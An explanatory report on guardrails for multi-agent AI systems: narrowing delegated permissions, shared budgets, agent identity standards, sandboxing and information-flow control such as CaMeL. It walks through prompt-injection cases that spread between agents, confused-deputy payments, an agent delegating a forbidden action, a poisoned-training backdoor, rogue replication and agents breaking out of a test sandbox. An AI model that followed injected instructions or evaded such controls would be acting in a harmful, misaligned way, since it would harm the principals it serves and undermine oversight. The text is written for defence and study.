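# Safety measures proposed for AI systems that create and work with other AI systems

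## What multi-agent AI systems are and how they fail

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. An agent is an AI model run in a loop by software that lets it plan, act through tools, see the result and continue. Software companies already sell coding products in which one agent splits up a programming job and starts other agents to work on the pieces at the same time. Other agents negotiate with suppliers, answer customers or set prices, and some now interact with agents that belong to somebody else. Researchers study the safety of these systems separately from that of single agents because agents that each pass their tests can still fail together, and because an organisation cannot always see or stop every agent that its own agents deal with.

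### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model answers once and stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides the software around the model into a harness and a scaffold. The harness runs the model in a loop, turning its output into an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returning the outcome to the model as new text. It can also pause for a person's approval before an action goes ahead. Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it has this loop. The scaffold supplies tools, services and often some form of memory.

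The loop also makes mistakes more harmful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it and mistake it for an instruction. In a chat window, the model gives a misleading answer, but a model with tools can be made to run code or send private data out of the company. Ordinary errors also grow, since each step of a long task builds on the result of the previous one.

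Agents do some kinds of work much better than others. Programming suits them because a computer can run and check the code, which exposes errors quickly and lets developers train models on the results. Reid and colleagues contrast this with law, where only a qualified practitioner can judge the answer, and with long-range planning, where nobody can say whether a plan was the best one. How easily work can be checked explains much of where multi-agent systems have and have not spread.

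An agent acts on the authority of a principal, a person or an organisation. The principal is accountable for what the agent does, since the agent cannot pay damages or lose its job. Verbs such as "plan" and "negotiate" are common in this field. Reid and colleagues use them too, but warn that they describe patterns of output and do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

### How agents affect each other

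Coding products usually use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and launches several other agents, called sub-agents. Delegation is passing a task to another agent, along with some authority to carry it out. Agents can also interact as peers, with none in charge, as when a buyer's agent and a seller's agent trade offers or several agents debate an answer and vote.

Some agents affect each other without exchanging messages, by changing files they share or setting prices in the same market, which alters the conditions other agents then act on. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with its name. Every agent that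 later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and the group spent four days looking for the contents while people repeatedly told them there were none.

The agents in a system need not differ from one another. A company can write one specification and run it a thousand times, and each instance has its own context (the text it is working from) and behaves as a separate agent. This is cheap, but any flaw in the specification appears in all thousand instances at once, a problem with no real equivalent in a human workforce.

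### Four ways in which one AI makes another

People speak loosely of "AI creating AI", and the phrase covers four activities that call for quite different safety measures.

The simplest way for an AI system to create another is for an orchestrator to start a new instance of a model for a task. The orchestrator gives the instance an assignment and some permissions, and the instance should end when the work does. The underlying model does not change.

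An agent can also configure a new agent by writing its instructions, choosing its tools, and perhaps picking a different model to run it. The new agent may then be able to do things its maker could not. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which an agent that lacks a permission sets up another agent to take the forbidden action for it.

An AI has a deeper effect when it helps train a new model. It may write training code, produce examples for the new model to learn from, or grade the new model's answers. This work helps set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the effects outlast any single task and reach every agent later built on the model. In an experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, attackers corrupted a small fraction of the recorded agent runs used as training examples. The resulting model had a hidden trigger that survived later training, and it leaked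 confidential information more than 80% of the time. It is hard to measure from outside how much model training work AI already does, but one indicator is rising fast. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, measures how much OpenAI's own researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay.

The last is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to computers where it can keep running. It may do this without anyone asking for the copy or knowing where it is. Reid and colleagues list "rogue replication" among the failures of ungoverned environments, because no party there has the authority to order a shutdown everywhere.

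Limiting the number of sub-agents, a common safety measure, keeps an orchestrator from launching too many copies, but it doesn't help when an AI has put a flaw into the next model's training data.

### A purchasing system and four ways it can fail

Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to buy 200 office chairs. The orchestrator launches a search agent to compare suppliers' websites, a negotiating agent to haggle over price and delivery, and a payment agent, the only one of the four with access to the company's bank account.

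Most of the parts of such a system already exist. Reid and colleagues note that agents from the firm Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within limits that Walmart sets, though people negotiate for the suppliers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a cardholder authorise an agent to complete a purchase and lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made it.

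One agent's error can pass through the rest of the system. Suppose the search agent mistakes the price of a seat cushion for the price of a chair. The negotiating agent secures a discount on the cushion, the payment agent pays the invoice, and 200 cushions arrive instead of chairs. Every agent after the first did its job correctly with the information it had.

The negotiating agent has no power to spend money, but when a supplier asks for a deposit, it forwards the request to the payment agent. The payment agent pays because it treats a request from inside the system as an order from the company. Security engineers call an agent whose authority is misused in this way a confused deputy.

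*A harmful instruction that spreads.* One supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to recommend that supplier and repeat the instruction in its report. The search agent does both, so the negotiating agent reads the instruction too and may pass it on to agents at other firms. Such instructions are already common where agents interact. Reid and colleagues report that researchers counted 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

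*A sub-agent left running.* The company changes its mind and shuts down the orchestrator. The shutdown does not reach the negotiating agent, which keeps making offers and commits the company to chairs it no longer wants.

A human purchasing department could suffer all four. Clerks misread prices, and fraudsters send fake invoices. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the Gradient Institute's work, says that none of the failures is entirely new, but that agents produce them faster and on a larger scale, with fewer chances for a person to step in. Some familiar remedies still work, such as keeping the right to order separate from the right to pay. Others, such as the threat of dismissal, do not work on software that the company will delete the same day anyway.

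### Who governs the whole

In the examples above, the company owned every agent, so it could in principle fix every fault. Reid and colleagues base their whole analysis on whether this is true, and distinguish three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under what they call singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can inspect them, rewrite their instructions or switch them off. The purchasing system fits this description as long as the suppliers' salespeople are human. But a company can leave this setting without noticing. If a supplier replaces its salesperson with an agent, the system now includes an agent that the company does not control, and it can fail in ways that the company's tests never covered.

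Federated governance means that several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The company's negotiating agent might deal with sellers' agents on an online marketplace whose terms bind everyone. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. Two national regulators share responsibility for the flight, but it is routine because both work within one international framework. The company can stop its own agents and the marketplace can suspend anyone's, but the company cannot inspect a seller's agent to see why it made an offer. Federated governance also brings together agents with conflicting interests. Sellers' agents that watch one another's prices may settle on a high price without communicating and without any seller having asked for it.

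In open environments, no one governs the whole system. The negotiating agent deals with whoever answers on the public internet, and one seller may be posing as twenty. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation has two options. It can restrict its agent to a narrow job with few tools, which is safer but gives up much of the benefit of having an agent. Or it can let the agent deal only with others that can prove they follow the same voluntary standards, which requires registries of identity and reputation that are still largely immature. Meanwhile, agents are building more of the environment. Among servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, a widely used protocol, the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

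A company changes the setting by choosing where to deploy its agents, and a more capable model does not by itself change it. Each new setting adds risks to those of the earlier ones, so an agent on the open internet can still make basic errors such as misreading the price of a chair.

### How common such systems are

Reid and colleagues judged that designed coordination between agents was rare in mid-2026, with coding as the main exception. Organisations had many agents but were not deliberately connecting them across different parts of the business. In systems with several components, one typically passed a customer's query to another and then stopped taking part, so often only one agent was active at a time. Reid and colleagues based this on conversations with a selection of firms, including insurers, marketplaces and start-ups, not on a count.

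Some industry figures are very different. According to HFS Research's *Design your agent OS to win the AI future*, an analyst firm's report on very large companies, 73% of those adopting agentic AI already run multi-agent systems, and a mature orchestrator typically runs about 12 agents. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since multi-agent systems are very common if the term includes a chatbot that forwards a query to another chatbot. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's survey, 51% of respondents had what they called AI agents in live use, but only 24% had anything the vendor would count as a true agent.

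Reports since August show the coding exception growing. Agents opened over 40% of all pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. By the summer, more than 10% of users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week, according to Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Those agents may have been working on unrelated tasks, so the share of users whose agents worked together may be lower.

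Outside coding, the evidence is thinner and mixed. In August, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reported a survey in which the median company was running three orchestration platforms, the software for coordinating agents, and 21% of companies could not halt an agent's runaway spending in real time. The number of platforms suggests that many firms are at least preparing to connect their agents. But in a McKinsey survey from May and June, summarised in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, only 12% of respondents were using agents at scale in IT, the leading field, and 3% in manufacturing. Those percentages cover all agents, connected or not.

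Companies are also limiting what agents can do on their own. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026), written for the OECD, draws on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. Agents were moving well past the pilot stage, but no organisation gave them unrestricted autonomy, and many required a person's approval at set points. Confidence in agents may also have fallen. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers a survey in which 56% of companies with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. The figure had been 75% a month earlier, though a change in who answered may account for part of such a steep drop.

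Nothing published since August overturns the finding that deliberately connected agents are uncommon outside coding, though no one has counted them properly. But agents that work for different employees already work in the same documents, calendars and code, so a firm with thousands of them has a multi-agent system even if no one designed it. Few organisations assess risk on that basis. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) reviewed the reports that 31 organisations had filed under an international code of conduct for AI developers. Of the 26 that build or deploy agents, eight described looking beyond the model to its tools, its data and the systems it connects to.

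### Where to put the guardrail

A guardrail is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour by agents, and there are six main proposals for multi-agent systems. The company buying chairs could narrow the permissions that each agent passes to the next, so that the payment agent can pay only for an approved order. It could isolate each agent, cap the number of copies and ensure that stopping the orchestrator also stops the other agents. It could have people or other AI models review what the agents do. The model's developer could train it to behave well toward other agents, such as by refusing a request that no principal has authorised. A marketplace or a regulator could set rules for all agents, with identity checks and automatic halts. Governments or AI laboratories could restrict the use of AI to build more capable AI, a measure that would apply before the company's agents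 exist.

Many of these measures can be combined, and few people argue for only one. They disagree about where safeguards should apply and which to rely on most. A company can limit its own agents immediately without anyone else's agreement, but those limits may miss failures that arise between its agents and someone else's. Rules for the environment the agents share could catch those failures, but they need the agreement of competitors, platforms and governments, which have so far built little of what such rules would require.

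## Permissions that narrow at each delegation

A company can start limiting its AI agents by restricting what they are permitted to do. Security engineers have long applied a rule called least privilege to employees and ordinary programs, giving each only the access its current task needs. When a company applies this rule to AI agents, it relies less on their good intentions because it has to trust each agent only with the access its task requires.

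*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses prompt injection to argue for narrow permissions. An attacker can trick an agent with email access into sending confidential documents to a stranger, but the same trick fails on an agent without email. The harm from an injection therefore depends on the authority the company has given the agent, as well as on how well the model resists. Muruaga wants engineers to assume that an attacker will eventually take control of some agent, and to put every check in software that the model cannot alter. An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" does not count as such a check, because it is just more text in the model's input.

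This approach appeals to engineers because one limit can block a harmful action regardless of its cause. A payment agent that can pay only approved suppliers cannot send money to a stranger, whether it misread an invoice, followed a planted instruction or developed a tendency to commit fraud during training.

### A delegation, step by step

Suppose the company buying office chairs has to pay deposits to several suppliers. A purchasing manager, the principal, logs in and authorises the orchestrator to pay approved suppliers deposits totalling up to $5,000 before Friday evening. The orchestrator receives a credential, a digitally signed record of those limits that other computers can verify.

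The orchestrator now needs a payment agent for one of the suppliers. It requests a new credential for the agent that only allows payments to that supplier, of at most $1,000, for one hour. Sharing its own credential would give the payment agent all of the orchestrator's permissions. The company's authorisation server, which issues credentials, checks the request against the orchestrator's own limits before granting it.

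When the payment agent tries to pay, its request goes to a gateway between the agents and the bank, which checks the agent's authority again. In Muruaga's design, the gateway lets an action through only if six conditions hold:

- The agent has a verified identity in the chain of delegation.
- The action falls within the agent's permissions and budget, and does not complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions.
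- The request belongs to this task and does not replay an old one.
- A person has approved the action, if its possible impact is high.
- The log is available to record it.
- The action fits the purpose declared at the start.

Suppose the company changes its mind about the chairs. It revokes the orchestrator's credential, and the gateway then refuses further payments from every agent whose authority came from the orchestrator. A negotiating agent that kept running after the orchestrator stopped could still write messages, but it could not commit the company to a purchase if placing an order also required a check at the gateway. Revocation does not affect a payment that has already reached the bank.

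### The narrowing rule

A child agent's permissions are at most its parent's permissions intersected with the needs of the child's task, and the child's credential expires no later than the parent's. Muruaga writes a set of permissions as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources an agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions it may not perform. Two sets combine like this:

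S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The child gets only the permissions that appear in both its parent's set and the set for its role, but it inherits the prohibitions from either set. Suppose an orchestrator that may search, send messages and pay creates a payment agent, and the company's standard role for payment agents covers paying and issuing refunds. The payment agent may pay, but it may not issue refunds, because the orchestrator could not, or send messages, because its role does not include that.

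Some combinations of permissions are forbidden because two permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent that may both read confidential files and send outside email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. The gateway therefore has to keep a record of what the agent has already done, which ordinary access control usually does not do.

Muruaga proves that under this rule the damage an agent can do never grows from one delegation to the next. The proof requires each child to inherit a record of how much of the budget the agents above it have used. A system that checks only whether each credential is narrower than the last does not meet this condition.

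### Ten payment agents and one budget

The orchestrator may spend $5,000, and it gives each payment agent a credential for $1,000. Each credential obeys the narrowing rule, since $1,000 is less than $5,000. But if the orchestrator launches ten payment agents, they can spend $10,000 in total without failing any check.

The rule compares a child's permissions with its parent's, but not with those of the other children. This is fine for permission to read a folder, because one agent's reading doesn't change the folder. But when agents share an allowance that runs out, such as money or paid requests to a service, several children can each stay within the parent's limit and together exceed it. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, states that the budget in one of its credentials is a ceiling for that credential alone, and that the software running the agents has to keep track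 of the total.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents which each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each pass their own check and spend 6, for a total of 12. The paper proposes that the company either keep a shared ledger that approves each payment against the running total, or divide the budget in advance into shares that add up to the whole, such as $500 for each of the ten agents. With fixed shares, money that one agent does not need is unavailable to another that does. *Provable Authority* (2026) takes the ledger approach, reserving each amount against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit before issuing a single-use credential.

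One drawback of a ledger is that agents must be able to reach it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show that if the connection between two groups of agents breaks, the two groups cannot both safely keep spending from the same undivided budget. Unless the company has divided the money beforehand, it must accept that some agents will stop.

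Programmers make mistakes even in the simple arithmetic of dividing a budget among agents. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's whenever the parent hands over work. An early version let a parent increase its own budget by giving a child a negative allowance. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran a budget, mostly by running up charges for the use of AI models. Khan went looking for these cases, so they are weak evidence of how common overruns are. Khan also tested several agents drawing on one budget at once. With an unprotected counter, two agents can read the same balance before either has spent anything, and the group overspent in all 30 runs. A simple fix, a counter that made agents take turns, prevented overspending in every run.

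Taking turns does not prevent overspending when a message is lost. Zhu and Wang describe a budget that covers two payments, one for each of two agents. The first agent spends its share. The second sends its payment, but the bank's reply is lost, so the controlling software assumes that the second agent has failed and returns its share to the budget. The first agent spends that too. Then the second agent's payment goes through, and the company has made three payments when it authorized two. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until the bank confirms whether it paid, however long that takes, and writing the amount off if the answer never comes. Their method stayed within budget in simulations of crashes, delays and repeated messages, but they have not tried it in a live business.

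### The confused deputy

Budgets don't prevent a payment that is within the limit but that nobody at the company wanted. The confused deputy in the purchasing system pays a deposit because the negotiating agent passed on a supplier's request, and it can do so because it has a valid credential and money to spend. Security engineers named this problem in the 1980s, when the deputies were ordinary programs.

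In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, meaning the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. For a language model, they argue, the zone covers nearly everything that does not set off its safety training or break its standing instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions, and models also tend toward sycophancy, so an agent may be slow to challenge a request from a person or another agent. Each agent in a long chain can therefore pass on a bad request without challenging it.

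Muruaga cites a trial of a related problem, prompt injection, with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model complied with some of the attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. On a second benchmark, six models complied at rates from 13% to 43%. An agent could find a request from a fellow agent even harder to refuse, because carrying out such requests is usually its job.

The narrowing rule offers a defence if the request carries the permissions of whoever made it. If the gateway treats the negotiating agent's message as a delegation, it allows only what both that agent and the payment agent are permitted to do. The negotiating agent has no permission to pay, so the payment fails. But if the gateway checks only the payment agent's standing permission to pay, it allows the payment. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that agents doing high-stakes work get access only when they need it and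 only until the task ends, which leaves fewer idle permissions for others to use.

### Separate identities for agents

None of this works if the gateway cannot identify the agent making a request. Many agents use the login of the person they work for, so when the purchasing manager's agent pays a deposit, the company's records list the manager as the payer.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials to distinguish the user from the agent. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs. It refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do, when its authority ends and where to check whether the user has withdrawn it. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the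 protocols that already let someone give a calendar application access to an airline booking without sharing a password.

The same paper sketches how limits might pass between organisations. In its example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes in plain English what its user has allowed. The accounting agent translates this into exact terms for its own system, such as read-only access to two columns of one year's transactions. The user or the first agent approves the translation before any data moves. The scheme relies heavily on the accounting side to enforce the terms, and South and colleagues concede that it could become the weak point.

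In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a review for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) finds that existing methods work well when one organisation's agents use that organisation's tools. Delegation across organisations is much harder, partly because of a trade-off in how agents obtain narrower credentials. If agents must request them from a central server, the company can easily revoke their access, but every delegation takes longer and depends on the server. Newer credential formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions itself and pass the result on without contacting the server. This suits fast-changing groups of agents from different firms, but there is no clear way to tell every holder that the original permission has ended, and South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem.

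One partial answer is to limit how many times a credential works. An agent that can act hundreds of times in seconds can do a lot before an hour-long credential expires, but a credential good for three payments allows at most three, even if news of its revocation arrives late. Another is for organisations to send each other security alerts through a shared protocol, so that when one revokes a credential, the others find out. A company should also delete the identity of an agent it has retired or no longer trusts, because an agent that has lost only its current credential may still be able to use its account to get another.

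*Intelligent AI Delegation* has the broadest scope, covering how to choose agents, monitor them and check their work as well as which permissions to give them. It treats delegation as a transfer of both authority and responsibility. Besides the narrowing rule, it allows for rules on which permissions an agent may grant at all, because an agent may be competent to use a tool but a poor judge of who else should have it. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system cancels active credentials all the way down the chain.

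Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to delegate only tasks whose results someone can verify, and to keep splitting a task until every part is verifiable. For long delegation chains, they suggest points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it in the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. The paper proposes this design but reports no experiment on it.

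### Which standards exist

A company can build much of this internally from published standards, but the parts written specifically for agents are less settled. The table gives the status of the main documents at the time South or Zhu and Wang described them.

| Document | Use for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Swaps a credential for a narrower one | Published 2020 |
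| SCIM | Creates and deletes accounts across systems | Published 2015 |
| Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication | Asks a person for approval on another device while the agent waits | Published |
| OAuth 2.1 | Updates the security rules of OAuth 2.0 | Draft, October 2025 |
| SCIM Agentic Identity Schema | Gives agents accounts of their own, with owners | Draft, October 2025 |
| OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users | Names both the user and the agent in one credential | Draft, October 2025 |
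| Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains | Carries the original user's identity to another organisation | Draft, October 2025 |
| Transaction Tokens for Agents | Passes the identities of user and agent along a chain of requests | Individual draft, October 2026 |

An individual draft is one that its authors have posted but no standards group has adopted. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

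Companies are already building systems before the drafts are final. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the payments firm Block runs a production system that gives software its own verifiable identity and connects it to OAuth. Google, Visa, and OpenAI (with Stripe) have each released a protocol for purchases by agents. Google's protocol, AP2, records the user's instructions in a signed mandate and can cap what the agent spends.

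The popular protocols still have gaps, according to Tomašev and colleagues. MCP, which connects agents to tools, gives an agent either full access to a tool or none. A2A, which connects agents to each other, has no standard place to attach proof that a task is complete. AP2, a payment protocol, cannot withhold a payment until someone has checked the work. They suggest adding a credential that could, for example, grant read-only access to a single folder on a server. Each agent in a chain could restrict the credential further.

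### What permissions cannot tell apart

Muruaga ran one of the more direct tests of this approach, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. After the agent's first legitimate action, the software inserted the attacker's action, as if the attacker had already taken over the model, so that only the permission system could block it. The system reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data or money to an outsider from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. It reduced the rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that deleted things, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered records or schedules.

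In 14 of the 18 attacks that still got through, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. If the task involves creating a calendar entry, the gateway cannot distinguish the user's entry from the attacker's. On a second benchmark, where many attacks needed only one permitted action, 60.4% of the attacks meant to cause direct harm succeeded. Muruaga does not regard this overlap in action types as a core limitation, since finer categories would catch more of these cases. That seems too optimistic, because even if the company restricts its payment agent to approved suppliers and a $1,000 limit, the agent can still pay $999 to the wrong approved supplier.

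The protection against leaks also depends on someone listing every dangerous combination of actions. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, the success rate of data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. The gateway's memory covers only one session, so an attacker can get past it by reading a file in one session and sending it in another. Tomašev and colleagues raise a similar worry that an adversary can divide a harmful project into innocent-looking parts before delegating it, so that an agent that sees only its own part has no grounds to refuse.

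Tight permissions also prevent agents from completing some legitimate tasks. When every rule was enforced and every action that needed approval was refused, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points. It fell by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. In the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% under the strict rules.

Broad tasks make the trade-off worse, because nobody knows in advance which permissions they will need. South gives the example of an analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget around to get more clicks. The agent may make hundreds of changes within seconds. If the analyst has to approve each one, she will soon approve them without looking. Approving everything beforehand gives the agent far more access than any single step requires, which least privilege is meant to prevent.

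When several people share an agent, someone must also decide whose permissions it starts from. If a finance director's agent answers questions in a group chat, it can look up salaries that the rest of the group has no right to see. It should use only the permissions that everyone in the chat has, but South found no popular protocol that supports this.

South and colleagues accept that open-ended tasks are hard to define and recommend limiting resources instead, since a company can list its databases, folders and accounts. A confused or malicious agent can then do harm only with the resources it has. A language model can make these lists less tedious to write by turning an instruction like "work on this project but stay out of the financial folders" into exact rules for the user to review. The model may mistranslate the instruction, and an attacker may try to influence it, so the scheme still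 relies on a person reading the rules carefully.

South's review suggests matching the checks to the risk. Routine actions within a set budget would go ahead, and unusual ones would wait until a person approves them on another device. Tomašev and colleagues would split a broad task into small ones, each with its own narrow permissions. This probably helps with honest tasks, but an adversary can hide the purpose of a task that is split this way.

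These replies reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't make it choose well among the actions it has left. Muruaga acknowledges this and says the system isn't meant to ensure that the agent chooses the right action. For many business tasks, limiting the loss may be enough. A company can decide that it can afford one misdirected $1,000 deposit, much as it accepts a similar risk when it gives an employee a payment card.

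Even that limit holds only if every action passes through the gateway. Some agents operate a web browser, clicking buttons in an account where the user has already logged in. According to South, these agents bypass the controls that companies have built into the connections between programs, and the website can hardly tell the agent from its user. Narrow credentials don't restrain an agent that has another way in, so engineers also have to control what its computer can reach, usually with a sandbox.

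## Isolation, limits on copies and shutdown

Companies will sometimes give an AI agent the wrong permissions, and even when the permissions are right, attackers will sometimes misuse them. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker's specially written email could make the assistant expose private data without anyone clicking on anything. The assistant couldn't have done its job without permission to read email.

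Containment is meant to stop the damage from such a failure from spreading. Engineers decide in advance which files, machines and other agents each agent can affect. Like narrow permissions, these limits work whatever caused the failure. In the chair-buying system, the search agent needs the tightest limits because it reads text that outsiders control on suppliers' websites.

### Sandboxes, networks and memory

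Coding agents run programs that nobody has read, so engineers usually confine them to a sandbox, a computing environment separate from the rest of the machine. A program in the sandbox cannot read passwords that other software keeps on the same computer, and if it deletes every file it can find, it destroys only the sandbox's copies.

Sandboxes can also separate agents from each other. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give a sub-agent its own copy of the code, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Claude Code then blocks a command if it cannot determine from the text that git, the program that manages versions of the code, will stay within that copy.

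An agent in a file sandbox can still send out any data inside the sandbox, so engineers also restrict its network connections, often to a list of approved addresses. If the search agent can reach only suppliers' websites, it can't follow a hidden instruction to upload the company's maximum price to an attacker's server, but it could still type the price into a form on a dishonest supplier's site. File and network isolation are separate protections, and a July update from Anthropic (2026) lets users turn off file isolation while keeping network isolation. Capable agents may get past both, as in July 2026, when agents in a supposedly isolated OpenAI test broke into another company's systems.

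Separate memory limits how far a bad instruction spreads. A Claude Code sub-agent normally starts without the main agent's conversation and sees only its task, its standing instructions and some information about the project. Text that misled one search agent is therefore absent from the context of another that starts later. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes a similar separation for stored data, in which each sub-agent has its own database that it does not share with its parent or siblings.

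*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes resetting every agent after each run. An agent could keep a record of how it did the job only if that record matched the logs of its actions. Resets make it harder for an agent to get around Muruaga's permission gateway by reading a confidential file in one session and sending it in the next, unless the agent can save the file somewhere the reset doesn't erase.

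### Fixed formats for messages

Agents usually report to each other in ordinary prose, which can carry a supplier's hidden instruction from the search agent to the negotiating agent. The company could instead require the search agent to return only a supplier number, a product code, a price and a delivery date. An ordinary program would reject anything else, including text such as "recommend this supplier" in a field that accepts only a number.

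OpenAI's Codex has an experimental feature of this kind for batch jobs, in which every sub-agent must return the same fields. But the summary and follow-up fields in the sample format in OpenAI's *Subagents* accept free text, so either could contain an instruction.

ElBendary wants ordinary programs, not language models, to check formats, because an attacker cannot persuade a program to make an exception. ElBendary acknowledges that these programs cannot check whether the content is true or harmful. For example, an incorrect price of $1 per chair would pass if it were in the right format.

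When agents need to exchange prose, the software can at least mark where it came from. Claude Code puts a header on each sub-agent's report to the main agent, stating that instructions and claims of approval in the report don't carry the user's authority. It also alters any text in the report that imitates Claude Code's own messages. Anthropic warns that the scan for such text doesn't check whether anything in the report is malicious. The header works only if the main agent follows it.

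### Information-flow control

A language model reads its instructions and its data as a single stream of text. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote in 2025 that there was no known way to make a model reliably follow instructions in one kind of text while safely applying them to another. Information-flow control instead uses software outside the model to label each piece of data with its source and restrict what the data can influence.

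CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known example. Suppose the purchasing manager asks an agent to find the price of 200 chairs on a supplier's website and email it to her.

1. A planning model reads her request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that opens the website, extracts the price and emails it to the manager. The planning model never sees the website.
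2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan line by line. When it opens the website, it labels the text with its source and treats it as untrusted.
3. Another model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns the price. The price keeps the label, as does anything the interpreter later computes from it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. A rule might allow emails containing bank details to go only to people with authority to see them.

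If the website contains a hidden instruction to email the bank details to a stranger, the model that reads the site may well be fooled. But that model cannot send email, and the instruction cannot add a step to the plan because the planning model has already written it.

The instruction can still corrupt the plan's existing steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the two models guarantees which actions can run and in what order, but not the values they use. A page can still supply a false price, which can decide who gets the order if the plan says to order from the cheapest supplier. The company's rules have to catch such cases, and a rule about who may read the bank details would not catch this one.

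The labels also miss a small leak. Suppose a secret determines whether one line of the program runs. If the line doesn't run, CaMeL adds no label, although an observer could learn the secret by seeing that nothing changed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this gap but notes that most such systems tolerate a leak of one yes-or-no answer per run.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks that Muruaga also used, with comparable performance on the tasks. Later tests found a greater loss of performance. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, no more than 1.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. But those models completed only 26.3%, 52.6% and 28.1% of their tasks, respectively, when not under attack.

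Some of this loss comes from planning without seeing the data. The form of a tool's output has to be known before the tool has run. The planning model also cannot plan a task whose steps appear only in untrusted data, such as following the ordering procedure on a supplier's website. Fides, a related design, plans one action at a time but still hides tool outputs from the planner, so it has the same difficulty. Other designs let the planner describe the tools it needs without seeing which ones the company has installed. *SPA* (2026), which extends this kind of protection to agents that persist across many requests, points out that the task then stops if no installed tool matches the description.

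### When protected agents give each other work

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL: an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

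The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans. But the orchestrator copied the summary, with the hidden instruction still in it, into its request to the notification agent. An agent in this design treats its parent as its user, so the notification agent's planner read the instruction as trusted text. It wrote a plan that sent the summary to the colleague and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

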